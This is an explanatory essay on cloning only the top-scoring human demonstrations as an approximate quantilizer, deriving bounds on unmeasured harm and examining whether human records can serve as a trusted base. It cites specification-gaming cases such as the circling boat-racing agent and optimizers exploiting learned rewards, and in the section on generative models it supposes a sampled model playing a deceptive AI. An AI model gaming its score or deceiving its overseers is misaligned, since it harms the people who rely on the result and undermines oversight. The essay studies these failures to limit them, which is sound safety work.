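# Imitating only the best human demonstrations as a form of quantilization

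## From human demonstrations to a quantilizer

Imitation learning trains a model on recordings of someone doing a task. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, the model learns to predict what the person did next from what they saw. A builder who wants better performance than the average recording can rank the recordings by a score and clone only the best, such as the top tenth.

Imitating only the best human demonstrations looks like ordinary data cleaning, but it also comes close to building a quantilizer, a type of agent that AI safety researchers proposed in 2015 for a different purpose. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of some trusted distribution of behavior. Staying close to that distribution limits how much worse than the distribution it can be, even on harms that nobody thought to measure. It is less clear how much of that limit remains when the trusted distribution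 is a set of human recordings and the agent is a neural network trained on the best of them.

### Why a clone does about as well as its demonstrators

A demonstration is one recorded piece of human behavior, such as a work session or a written answer. It often covers a whole episode, which is the full sequence of situations and actions. If π(a | s) is the probability that a model gives to action a in situation s, behavior cloning trains the model to maximize the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded steps. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which used the method on recorded games of StarCraft II, compares it to training a language model. The comparison is close, since a language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it, and behavior cloning teaches a model to predict the next action from the situation. For language-model agents, the same kind of training is called supervised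 fine-tuning. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that carry out research tasks, describes it as a common warm-up before reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to raise a numerical reward.

That training objective doesn't measure how well the task is done. If the trained model, or imitator, reproduces the demonstrators' probabilities exactly in every situation, its episodes follow the same distribution as theirs, and so does anything one could measure about those episodes. For example, if the demonstrators fail at one job in five and occasionally break something, the imitator fails and breaks things at the same rates.

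Real imitators only approximate this. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, bound the shortfall, which is the demonstrator's expected total reward minus the imitator's, on a reward that the imitator never sees. Their analysis does not assume that the demonstrator performs well. In the simplest case, where the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and the class of models includes that behavior, the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. In long tasks, a small early mistake can put the imitator in a situation that no demonstrator ever recorded, leading to further mistakes. More data and better training help with this, but at best they make the imitator perform as well as the people it copies.

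So better behavior has to come either from better data or from writing down what "better" means and optimizing for it directly. *AlphaStar Unplugged* describes a trade-off in the first option. Cloning mimics whatever it trains on, so higher-quality games should give better play, but filtering also leaves fewer games to learn from.

### What goes wrong when a system maximizes the score

Direct optimization works very well when the score captures everything the designer cares about, but the score usually leaves something out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, collects some of the standard failures. A system trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved under a reward for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. In a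 hypothetical case from the quantilizer literature, a stock-trading agent that maximizes profit has no incentive to avoid causing a market crash.

Replacing a handwritten score with one learned from human judgments does not remove the problem. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) states that the optimal behavior under a learned reward "will inevitably find and exploit inaccuracies" in that reward.

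A score can look accurate when checked against ordinary human behavior and still fail this way. Suppose the check finds that the score overstates the true value by only a small amount on average. That average gives almost no weight to actions people almost never take. If people take some action once in a million sessions, the score can overstate that action's value by up to a million times the average error, and the average will still be small. A maximizer takes whichever action has the highest score, however rare the action is, and a hugely inflated score could easily be the highest.

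### The quantilizer

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the AI safety organization Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise.

The base distribution, D, is a probability distribution over behaviors that the designer is willing to trust. It might be the distribution of what people do when given the task. The score is the number used to rank behaviors, and the scorer is the person, rule or trained model that assigns it. The hidden cost is the harm that the score does not measure. The usual analysis assumes this cost is zero or positive, which means the score can omit harms but not benefits. In Carey's equivalent formulation, true performance is the sum of an explicit reward (the score) and an implicit reward that nobody wrote down, so the hidden cost is the implicit reward with its sign reversed.

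A quantilizer sorts behaviors by score, keeps the top fraction p of the base distribution, and samples at random from what is left, in the proportions that the base had. For a behavior x inside the top fraction, the new probability is

Q(x) = D(x) / p,

and for a behavior below the cutoff it is zero. Dividing by p makes the probabilities sum to one again. Q is the filtered distribution. If a behavior straddles the cutoff, it gets whatever probability remains.

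For example, suppose that administrators who find a full disk add storage a quarter of the time, compress old logs half the time, and restart the server the remaining quarter, and that the score ranks the three actions in that order. With p = 1/4, the quantilizer always adds storage. With p = 1/2, it adds storage half the time and compresses logs the other half. With p = 3/8, it adds storage two times in three, because that action fills 2/8 of the 3/8 available. At p = 1, it behaves like the administrators. As p approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that can only choose among actions administrators sometimes take.

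The parameter p is a share of the probability, so the number of options on the list doesn't matter. Adding a thousand fixes that no administrator ever uses would change nothing in this example, however high they scored.

Human behavior was a candidate for the base from the start. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's proposal, suggests actions "weighted by how likely a human is to perform them", and describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It also addresses an objection to satisficing, the older idea of settling for any option that is good enough. A satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work, since that would be a very effective way to get a good enough result. People given an ordinary task rarely do that, so a quantilizer with a human base would rarely do it either.

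### Ranking, discarding and cloning

Taylor's definition specifies what to sample from but not how to build a system that does it. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on a web forum where much of this discussion took place, still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In practice, nobody can write down D(x) for every way a person might carry out a task.

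Recordings get around this. A commenter on the same forum gave an example in a discussion of a 2021 post. Suppose people steer a humanoid robot by joystick to make coffee and succeed about half the time, and the robot is then trained to be a quantilizer with p = 25%. Since half of the attempts succeed, the best quarter are all successes, and the robot should do better than the people who steered it. The commenter contrasts this with a base of random motor signals. Nearly all of those make the robot twitch on the floor, so p would have to be extremely small for the robot to do anything useful, and little of the protection would remain with p that small.

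Each joystick attempt is a draw from the base distribution D, so a large collection of attempts stands in for D without anyone having to write D down. Sorting the attempts by score and discarding the lower ones serves as the definition's cutoff, and the remaining attempts are draws from Q, or close to it. Behavior cloning then uses these attempts to build the sampler that the definition leaves out, which can produce new behavior in the same proportions. All of the selection happens before training, so the finished robot doesn't search for high-scoring actions or need the scorer while it runs.

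This is an approximation in at least two ways, both of which Carey points out. The builder has only samples from the base distribution, and the imitator only approximates the filtered distribution, while the guarantee applies to the exact one. The scoring also differs, because Taylor's agent ranks actions by their expected utility, while the builder will often rank recorded attempts by their actual outcomes, which depend partly on luck.

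### Top-percent cloning in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers have also used this procedure, for reasons that had little to do with hidden harm. They often have a fixed set of recorded episodes of mixed quality and want to get the best behavior they can from it. *BAIL* (2019) selected the best 25% of recorded situation-action pairs and trained on them by imitation. It judged each pair by how close its return came to an estimate of the best return achievable from that situation.

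In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) named the version that ranks whole episodes Percentile Behavior Cloning. They were mainly studying a different model, which takes a desired total reward as input and generates actions to match. To test whether that model was just imitating the good part of its data, they built a baseline that ranks episodes by total reward, keeps the top 10%, 25% or 40%, and clones them. They called it "not a realistic approach" because finding the best percentage meant trying out the resulting agents in the environment. Their episodes also came mostly from artificial agents rather than people. Later work treats the baseline as a method in its own right. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) calls it Filtered Behavior Cloning and keeps either the successful episodes or the top x%.

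Carey joined the two ideas in 2019, two years before *Decision Transformer*. The demonstrations came from people playing three simple games (Mountain Car, a simulated hopping robot and Video Pinball). Carey ranked the demonstrations by a deliberately flawed score, cloned the top fraction and called the result a quantilizer. Reinforcement learning researchers use the same procedure and differ from safety researchers mainly in their aim. They filter demonstrations to raise the score, while safety researchers also want to limit harms the score doesn't measure.

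### A hundred thousand sessions

Suppose a company has recorded 100,000 sessions, in each of which a system administrator worked on one task at a terminal. An automatic scorer rates each session for task success, based on whether the service came back up, whether the tests passed, and how long the task took.

In 10 of the sessions, the administrator silently destroyed data, perhaps by deleting a folder of backups to free up a full disk. The scorer never checks the backups, so these sessions lose no points, and some may score well because deleting files is quick. The builder does not know how many of these sessions there are or which ones they are.

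If each of the ten sessions has a hidden cost of 1 and every other session has a hidden cost of 0, the average hidden cost in the record is 10 / 100,000, or one in 10,000. A faithful clone of the full record would destroy data at about that rate. A system trained to maximize the score need not stay near that rate. If deleting backups is the fastest way to finish, it might do so in every session where a disk is full.

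The builder takes the middle course, keeps the 10,000 sessions with the highest scores (p = 10%) and trains an imitator on those. That involves a number of choices:

1. How much hidden harm to accept. Keeping the top tenth can multiply the average hidden cost by at most ten, and someone has to decide whether ten times the administrators' own rate is tolerable.
2. Whether this record can serve as the base at all. It may leave out the situations the imitator will face, or include people nobody should copy.
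3. What does the scoring. Automatic tests are one possibility; a model trained on human ratings is another, and it brings errors of its own.
4. What to rank. The company could rank whole sessions, or single commands, or sessions only against others on the same task. If it ranks everything together, the top tenth may turn out to be mostly password resets.
5. Whether to use a hard cutoff. The alternatives are to keep every session and give the better ones more weight, or to clone everything and pick the best of several attempts when the system runs.
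6. How large a fraction to keep, and how many sessions to record in the first place. A smaller fraction raises the average score but leaves less to train on.
7. How to train the imitator, given that a neural network will not reproduce the kept sessions exactly and will meet situations that none of them contain.
8. How to check the finished imitator. The harm in question is rare and the scorer is blind to it, so a good average score on a few hundred test tasks is almost no evidence about the backups.

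## What keeping the top fraction guarantees

If an imitator reproduced the 10,000 kept sessions in exactly the right proportions, it would destroy data at most ten times as often as the administrators do. The short proof doesn't require identifying which sessions are destructive.

### The bound on hidden cost

Give every behavior x a weight w(x), equal to 1 if the filter keeps x and 0 if the filter discards it. The filtered distribution is then

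Q(x) = D(x) · w(x) / p.

The density ratio Q(x)/D(x) is how many times as likely a behavior x is under Q as under the base distribution D. Here it equals w(x)/p, so it is 1/p for everything kept and zero for everything else. At p = 10%, each kept behavior becomes ten times as likely, and no behavior's probability rises by more than that factor.

Now let c(x) be the hidden cost of x. Writing E for an average under the distribution in the subscript,

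E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x) c(x) = (1/p) Σ D(x) w(x) c(x) ≤ (1/p) Σ D(x) c(x) = E_D[c] / p.

The inequality holds because replacing every weight with 1 only adds back the costs of the discarded behaviors, and none of those costs is negative. If the score could also miss benefits, some costs would be negative and this step would fail. In MIRI's summary of Taylor's result, the average cost is at most 10 times that of the base when keeping the top tenth, and at most 100 times when keeping the top hundredth.

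The derivation doesn't use the score, so the bound holds even with a terrible scorer. It also holds for every possible hidden cost at once. If c is 1 when a particular event happens and 0 otherwise, the event's probability under Q is at most 1/p times its probability under D, so events that never happen under D never happen under Q.

The bound describes a worst case, and the true increase may be much smaller. The base average splits into two parts:

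E_D[c] = p · (average cost of what is kept) + (1 − p) · (average cost of what is discarded).

The kept sessions reach the full factor of 1/p only if the discarded ones contain no hidden harm. If kept and discarded sessions are equally harmful on average, filtering doesn't change the expected harm. If sessions with better scores tend to be more careful, filtering makes the imitator safer than the administrators.

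The bound is informative only for harms whose rate in the base is below p. If administrators leave a security hole in 20% of sessions, for example, keeping the top tenth gives an upper limit of 200%, so every kept session could still have one.

### Counting the destructive sessions

Counting gives the same result in the running example. In the worst case, all 10 destructive sessions are among the 10,000 kept, so the rate rises tenfold, from 10 in 100,000 to 10 in 10,000.

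If the score were unrelated to data loss, about one of the ten would pass the filter, and the rate would stay about the same. If five of the ten passed, the rate would be 1 in 2,000.

The argument holds even if one of the ten sessions wiped out a hospital's data and accounts for nearly all the harm. The total harm in the kept sessions can't exceed the total in the whole record, and there are a tenth as many kept sessions, so their average harm is at most ten times as high. By chance, another 100,000 sessions from the same administrators might contain 6 destructive ones, or 14. Averaged over such records, the harm per kept session is still at most 1/p times the harm per session under D, whatever rule chose which sessions to keep.

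In 100,000 new tasks, the administrators would destroy data about 10 times, and a perfect imitator of the kept sessions would do so at most about 100 times on average.

### Ties at the cutoff

Automatic scores are often coarse. Suppose 8,000 sessions score above 95 and another 6,000 score exactly 95. If the builder wants 10,000, only a third of the tied sessions will fit.

One solution is to give each tied session a weight of 1/3. In general, the weight is (p − a)/t, where a is the share of sessions above the cutoff and t is the share at the cutoff. The cost bound still holds because its proof requires only that the weights lie between 0 and 1 and average to p. Carey proves that the cap also holds for a single behavior that straddles the cutoff. The behaviors at or above the cutoff have a combined base probability of at least p, so the probability left over for the straddling behavior is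 at most 1/p times its base probability.

The builder can also choose 2,000 of the tied sessions at random, or take the 2,000 shortest, because either way 10,000 of the 100,000 sessions are kept. Keeping the whole tied group raises the fraction to 14% and lowers the cap to about 7.1. Dropping the whole group leaves 8% and raises the cap to 12.5. The bound depends on the fraction actually kept, which may differ from the fraction the builder asked for.

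### Distance from the base

A common measure of how far one distribution has moved from another is the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken under the new distribution. For a filtered distribution it is easy to compute. Every behavior that Q can produce has the same ratio, 1/p, so the average is over a constant:

KL(Q‖D) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/D(x)) = log(1/p).

At p = 10% this is 2.303 nats (natural logarithm) or 3.32 bits (base 2). The identity is standard, and *LITE* (2025), a paper on estimating which of several uncertain quantities is largest, proves it as a lemma for any distribution conditioned on an event.

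The chi-squared divergence, another common measure, averages the squared relative change in probability. It works out to

Σ (Q(x) − D(x))² / D(x) = Σ Q(x)²/D(x) − 1 = 1/p − 1,

which is 9 at p = 10%.

| Fraction kept (p) | Highest density ratio | KL, nats | KL, bits | Chi-squared | Highest possible rate of destroyed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.693 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.386 | 2.00 | 3 | 1 in 2,500 |
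| 10% | 10 | 2.303 | 3.32 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 4.605 | 6.64 | 99 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6.908 | 9.97 | 999 | 1 in 10 |

These formulas assume that every weight is 0 or 1. Fractional weights for ties make the divergences slightly smaller. In the example with 6,000 tied sessions, the KL divergence falls from 2.303 to about 2.08 nats.

Among all distributions that use only the kept behaviors, the filtered distribution is also the closest to the base in KL. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011) proves this to justify a way of storing the uncertain output of text-recognition software. The filtered distribution has the smallest maximum density ratio as well. The kept behaviors have a combined probability of p under the base and 1 under the new distribution, so at least one of them must become at least 1/p times as likely. Any uneven weighting pushes some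 of them above 1/p. For instance, if the builder trains twice as heavily on the best 1,000 of the 10,000 kept sessions, the maximum rises from 10 to about 18.

### Why a cap on the ratio is stronger than a limit on KL

Describing the filter's guarantee as a KL divergence of "2.3 nats from human behavior" omits most of the protection. The description is tempting because developers who train language models with reinforcement learning often limit the KL divergence from a starting model.

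van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, study a family of divergences indexed by a number called the order. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, and order infinity is the logarithm of the highest density ratio. They show that the divergence never falls as the order rises. A cap of 1/p on the ratio therefore implies a KL of at most log(1/p), but the implication doesn't run the other way. For a distribution conditioned on a set, every order gives the same value, log(1/p). The KL figure happens to carry the whole guarantee in this case, but only because we already know that the distribution came from a filter.

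Take an agent known only to be within 2.303 nats of the administrators. How often could it destroy data? The KL-cheapest way to raise the rate is to increase the probability of the destructive sessions and scale everything else down evenly. If the new rate is r, the divergence is

r · log(r / 0.0001) + (1 − r) · log((1 − r) / 0.9999).

Setting this to 2.303 nats gives r ≈ 0.318. An agent within the KL limit could destroy data in nearly a third of its sessions, whereas the cap on the ratio allows at most 1 in 1,000.

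The gap arises because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. Making an event 3,000 times more likely adds only about 8 nats per occurrence, and KL averages this over all sessions, including the ones where nothing goes wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more extreme result for heavy-tailed quantities, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. For such a quantity, a new distribution can have an arbitrarily high average while its KL divergence from the base stays arbitrarily small.

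For example, suppose the chance that a session's hidden cost exceeds t is 1/t², for t of 1 or more, so the average cost is 2. Shifting just enough probability onto costs above one million that they occur once in 10,000 sessions raises the average above 100. The KL divergence is still under 0.002 nats, because so few sessions have changed. The density ratio for those sessions is about 100 million, so capping the ratio at 10 would rule out this shift and keep the average cost from exceeding 20.

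A KL limit does somewhat restrict behavior that the base almost never produces. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of text that a reward model would rate highly, and the highest-rated one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under the starting language model. Producing that string just 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence. Human recordings differ because the harms of interest are often mistakes that somebody in the record made, so their probability is more like one in 10,000 than one in e^1,340.

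### Why no other strategy improves on it

The argument so far shows that quantilizing is safe in a limited sense. Taylor also proved that it is optimal, and Carey restates the proof. The proof's two parts can be illustrated with the earlier full-disk example, where administrators add storage (1/4 of the time), compress logs (1/2) or restart the server (1/4).

**The highest ratio determines the worst case.** Let S be any strategy, and let r be the highest density ratio S(x)/D(x) of any behavior x. Suppose the builder knows only that the hidden cost averages at most k under the base D. The earlier proof, with r in place of 1/p, shows that the expected hidden cost of S is at most r · k. Some possible hidden cost always reaches this limit. Let x* be the behavior with the highest ratio, and suppose it has a hidden cost of k/D(x*) while every other behavior has a hidden cost of zero. The average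 under D is then k, and the average under S is S(x*) · k/D(x*) = r · k.

An agent that always adds storage has r = 4. If adding storage is the only harmful action, this agent does four times as much harm as the administrators. So no strategy with a maximum ratio above 1/p can match the quantilizer's worst-case guarantee. A strategy that does something the administrators never do has no guarantee, because the hidden harm of that action could be any size without affecting the average under D.

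Carey points out that a seemingly cautious agent, one that maximizes a weighted sum of the score and some measure of resemblance to the demonstrations, can still settle on one action. When actions vary continuously, as with the force on a robot's joint, any single action has probability zero under the base distribution, so the worst case is unlimited.

**The quantilizer gets the highest expected score under a given cap.** The cap limits S(x) to at most D(x)/p. A strategy maximizes the expected score by giving the top-scoring behavior as much probability as the cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This covers exactly the top fraction p of the base, which is the definition of a quantilizer. Any other strategy under the same cap gives some behavior less probability than the cap allows while giving some to a lower-ranked one. Moving probability from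 the lower to the higher raises the expected score, or leaves it unchanged if the two are tied.

Suppose the three fixes score 10, 6 and 2. An agent that always compresses logs has a maximum ratio of 2 and an expected score of 6. The quantilizer with p = 1/2 has the same maximum ratio but an expected score of 8, because it adds storage half the time and compresses logs the other half.

The same mathematics appears in financial risk theory, where a standard measure is the average loss over the worst few percent of outcomes. *Mathematical Foundations of Distributionally Robust Multistage Optimization* (2021) expresses this measure as the highest expected loss under any reweighting with a capped density ratio. With "score" in place of "loss", the measure becomes the quantilizer's expected score. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022) uses weights between 0 and 1 with a fixed average,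 and its formula has a separate term for outcomes exactly at the threshold, which corresponds to the partial weights for ties.

Together the two parts settle which strategy to use when the hidden cost could be anything that averages at most k under the base. Take any strategy with highest ratio r and replace it with the quantilizer with p = 1/r. The worst-case hidden cost stays the same and the expected score is at least as high. The quantilizer then guarantees an expected score minus hidden cost of at least

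E_Q[score] − k/p.

Keeping the top fraction is optimal in this sense only if the builder knows nothing else about the harm. A builder who knows that deleted backups are a problem can first remove the sessions that contain such deletions. The result also doesn't imply that p should be small, because lowering p raises both the expected score and k/p. In some tasks, the best guarantee comes from copying the administrators without any filtering.

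### The argument about bits

The 2021 forum post that prompted the joystick example argued that a quantilizer is effectively a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/p) bits, or 3.32 bits for the top tenth. MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and found the idea unsatisfactory, so the post concluded that quantilizers were a failure too.

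If p is one in 2ⁿ, an optimizer limited to slightly more than n bits can do at least as well as the quantilizer. In a long, fixed list of strategies that a pseudo-random generator has drawn from the base, the first strategy from the top fraction should appear around position 2ⁿ, and writing down that position takes about n bits. Conversely, if the base consists of random programs, any strategy with an n-bit description makes up about one part in 2ⁿ of it. A quantilizer with p slightly below 2⁻ⁿ must therefore choose the best such strategy or one that scores as well.

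The base-2 logarithm of 1/p measures how much selection the filter applies, and it equals the KL divergence in bits. A very small p is dangerous. At thirty bits, for example, the filter keeps about one part in a billion, so a plan that people carry out once in a billion sessions could become the agent's normal behavior.

But the conclusion doesn't follow for a filter that keeps the top tenth of human sessions. Suppose an optimizer is given ten sessions drawn at random from the record and picks one, a choice that takes 3.32 bits. Even if it selected for sessions that destroyed data, it would find one in at most about 1 in 1,000 sets of ten, which is also the quantilizer's limit. So with a human base, counting bits gives the same 1/p bound and no reason to reject it. A commenter on the post made much the same point about keeping the top quarter, which is equivalent to an imitator of humans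 plus a superintelligence that can only supply two bits of the imitator's random seed.

The post also compares scores, but two agents with similar scores can differ in how their harm is distributed. The post's optimizer chooses from a fixed list of ten sessions. It might choose a destructive session every time if the list includes one, and it will never destroy data otherwise. The quantilizer draws again for each task. The two have the same upper limit on harm when averaged over all the lists that could have been generated, but if a company deploys one fixed list on every server, the harm on all of them depends on that list.

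The equivalence is also accurate only up to a constant number of bits. That constant hardly matters at 1,000 bits but matters a great deal at 3.32, because each extra bit doubles the cap on the density ratio. An extra 10 bits would raise the cap from 10 to 10,240, and the bound on destroyed data would exceed 100%.

The converse also depends heavily on the base. A strategy with a short description makes up a noticeable share of random programs, but people may almost never use it. For example, a command that wipes a server can fit on one line, but administrators almost never run it on a working machine. An ordinary output limit restricts only how much the AI can express, while a human base also restricts the content to things people have done.

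Repeated selection adds up quickly when measured in bits. If an agent ran 20 commands in a session and drew each one separately from the top tenth of what administrators would do at that point, the selection could total 66 bits.

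## Deciding whether a human record can serve as the base

The bound on harm is a multiple of the harm in the base. A filter that allows up to ten times the base's rate of destructive sessions may be acceptable if that rate is one in 10,000, but if administrators destroyed data in one session in 50, the same filter would allow it in up to one in five. A builder therefore has to examine the record before choosing a cutoff, starting with whether the bound applies to it at all.

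### When the score also misses benefits

The proof assumed that the score can omit harms but not benefits. But administrators also do useful work that the score doesn't count. Suppose that in 20 of the 100,000 sessions, the administrator noticed that a nightly backup job had been failing for weeks and repaired it without being asked. Each repair prevents a loss as large as a destructive session causes. Repairs take time, which lowers the score, and all 20 sessions fall below the top tenth.

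Over the whole record, the 20 repairs that prevented losses outweigh the 10 sessions that destroyed data, so the average hidden cost is −1 in 10,000. The kept sessions can still have a positive average. If the filter keeps all ten destructive sessions and no repairs, their average hidden cost is 1 in 1,000, whereas multiplying the overall average by ten gives −1 in 1,000. A record of the same size with 1,000 destructive sessions and 1,010 repairs would have the same overall average, but a tenth of the kept sessions could destroy data.

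Carey works out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions about the implicit reward, the hidden cost with its sign reversed. The hidden cost must again average at most k under the base. Carey requires this because a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then demonstrate it properly.

| What the score can miss | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed score plus implicit reward |
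|---|---|---|
| Losses of any size, no gains | Quantilizer | E_Q[score] − k/p |
| Losses of any size, gains up to c | Quantilizer | E_Q[score] − k/p − (1 − p)c/p |
| Losses up to c, gains of any size | Maximizer or plain imitator, whichever guarantees more | Highest score − c, or E_D[score] − k |
| Losses and gains of any size | Plain imitator | E_D[score] − k |

Allowing even modest gains makes the quantilizer's guarantee much weaker. At p = 10%, the filter discards nine sessions for every one it keeps, and each of the nine could contain a hidden gain of c that offsets a loss in the kept one. If c is the value of preventing one data loss, the guarantee weakens by the equivalent of nine data losses per session, which makes it useless.

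If losses are limited to c but gains are unlimited, quantilizing never beats the better of plain imitation and maximizing the score. The three disk fixes have scores of 10, 6 and 2, with an average of 6. If k is 1, plain imitation guarantees 6 − 1 = 5. Always adding storage guarantees 10 − c, which is better if c is below 5. The quantilizer with p = 1/2 has an expected score of 8, but it never restarts the server. A large hidden gain from restarting could offset a loss of c on both of the other fixes, so the quantilizer guarantees only 8 − c. A program that can at worst waste an hour of computing time fits this case, and its builder may as well maximize the score.

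When neither losses nor gains have a limit, every strategy except exact imitation can do arbitrarily badly, because it takes some actions more often than people do and others less often. Suppose adding storage has a hidden loss of L and restarting the server has a hidden gain of L. People do each a quarter of the time, so the gains and losses in the base average to zero. The quantilizer with p = 1/2 adds storage half the time and never restarts, so it loses L/2 on average, and L can be arbitrarily large.

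Carey's condition limits only the net of gains and losses. Most real work can go unexpectedly well or badly, but a builder who can limit the losses separately recovers the original bound, because the proof works for any measure of loss that is never negative. In the example, the limit of 1 in 1,000 on destroyed data holds however many repairs the record contains. An auditor should therefore count destructive sessions without subtracting repairs. The filter may still discard every repair, and the builder has to accept that or add repairs to the score.

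Counting losses separately doesn't help much when ordinary actions are often very good or very bad. An emergency dispatcher who sends the only ambulance to one address may save a life there but lead to a death elsewhere. The net effect of the dispatcher's choices may be excellent, but the harm counted alone is large, and ten times that harm is too high a limit to be useful. MIRI notes that Taylor had already identified this as a situation where quantilizers behave poorly. Routine jobs such as freeing disk space are better candidates because most sessions do no harm.

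### How much harm people already do

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn questions whether filtering a model of human behavior is worth the danger. Jermyn imagines training a model on human text and asking it how a good person would carry out some task. A single sample gives roughly what a random good person would do, which is very unlikely to involve taking over the world but also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry.

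To get more capability, the builder can ask the model to imitate an unusually capable person, or draw many samples and use the best. Either method can lead the model to play characters the builder has less reason to trust. It might play a biologist whose beneficial invention also makes pandemics easier to engineer. With enough samples, it might play a better biologist than any now alive, or a deceptive AI posing as one. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base to the extent that it is more powerful.

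One commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than other kinds of optimizer on tasks that don't need much filtering, not safer than the model they sample from. The commenter expected the statistical trade-off to matter less than the possibility that the training distribution was already unsafe.

The reply seems right for moderate values of p. Suppose the model plays a deceptive AI once in a million samples. Keeping the top tenth (p = 0.1) raises that to at most once in 100,000, and halving p only doubles this limit. If the builder has misjudged the base and the true rate is once in a thousand, the limit is a thousand times higher. Jermyn's worry becomes the main one when p is very small, because if p is one in a million, every output could come from the deceptive AI.

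Recordings also remove some of the imaginary characters. Every session in the company's record actually happened, so the filter can't select a brilliant administrator who never existed. Jermyn also objected that drawing 1/p samples takes a lot of computation for a small amount of selection. The commenter suggested training a second model on filtered data to fix this, and cloning the best demonstrations does essentially that.

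Another commenter pointed out that the guarantee depends on a limit to the hidden harm, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. Strictly, the guarantee requires only that the average harm under the base be finite, so no single behavior needs a maximum. Jermyn's doubt is still reasonable, because it may not be possible to estimate that average from a record. If most of the expected harm comes from a disaster that people cause once in ten million sessions, a record of 100,000 sessions will probably contain no example of it.

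More common harms are easier to measure. The builder can draw sessions at random from the unfiltered record and have experts look for damage. If they find none in 3,000 sessions, the rate of harm is probably below 1 in 1,000 (with 95% confidence), which would put the rate in the top tenth below 1 in 100. Showing that the overall rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean sessions.

Some of the harm may come from a few people, such as an employee whom the company later dismissed for stealing data. The builder can remove that person's sessions before ranking the rest. If those sessions make up 5% of the record, the top tenth of the remainder is 9,500 sessions, so the cap relative to the original record rises from 10 to about 10.5. This small increase is worth accepting to remove a known source of harm.

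### What the recordings leave out

The bound compares the imitator with the distribution the recordings came from, which may differ from how people behave in general. Suppose incident reports show that the company's administrators destroy data in 1 session in 10,000, but the company recorded only a fifth of its sessions and nobody knows why it recorded those. In the worst case, the recorded fifth includes every destructive session. The rate in the record is then 1 in 2,000, and the rate in the top tenth could reach 1 in 200. Recording acts as an earlier filter, so its factor of five multiplies the factor of ten from selecting the top tenth. Choosing the recorded sessions at random would avoid this extra factor on average.

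Selective recording can also make the work look safer than it is. If administrators switch off the recorder before risky work, the remaining sessions may show no one destroying data. The bound relative to those sessions is correct but covers only the kinds of work they contain. An imitator that later has to do the risky work will have no careful example of it to copy.

Gaps within a session can be worse. Suppose an administrator phones a colleague to confirm that a second copy of a folder exists and then deletes the folder. The recording shows only the deletion. An imitator that reproduces the recording perfectly will delete folders without phoning anyone, and sometimes there will be no second copy. The proof assumes that a behavior does the same harm no matter who carries it out. That assumption fails here because the administrator checked for a second copy and the imitator does not, so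 at any value of p the imitator can cause harm that never happened in the base.

Carey requires demonstrations to supply whatever the score omits. This record would fail that requirement because it leaves out the phone call, which is part of doing the job safely. The builder could add chat logs and support tickets to the recordings, or drop sessions in which people relied on information the imitator won't have.

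Some harm also appears late. If nobody tries to restore a deleted backup for six months, an audit of last week's sessions will miss the damage. The bound still covers such harm, because it doesn't depend on when anyone notices, but the auditor will underestimate the base rate. Older sessions give a better estimate, though they may involve software the company no longer runs.

### Demonstrations that people did not write

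Older sessions are also less likely to contain the work of language models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of the web pages that automated crawlers can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from near zero before 2022. They sampled 5.1 million pages and corrected for the detection software's errors. The share was 11.6% on the most central websites and 27.5% on the least connected ones, so a dataset's source matters a great deal. They also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9%.

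Paying people to produce demonstrations, as builders often do, doesn't guarantee human work either. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys about privacy with 250 paid participants in July and August 2025, and logged keystrokes and pasted text. They suspected AI use by under 10% of participants on the platform Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, though they couldn't confirm who had used it. All the participants had approval rates above 98%, so a good reputation was not much of a safeguard. On Prolific, they saw no suspected cases after asking people not to use AI. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers.

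Suspicious material can also stay in a dataset after someone notices it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from online workers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and six of the 44 had included them without any special treatment. The true number affected is probably higher, since researchers with more than five years of experience were more likely to report seeing AI-written answers.

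Filtering for the best demonstrations can concentrate AI-produced ones, just as it concentrates harm. If AI produced 8% of the demonstrations, its work could make up 80% of the top tenth. If it produced 10% or more, its work could fill the top tenth, and the builder would be cloning a language model while believing that the demonstrators were the company's best people.

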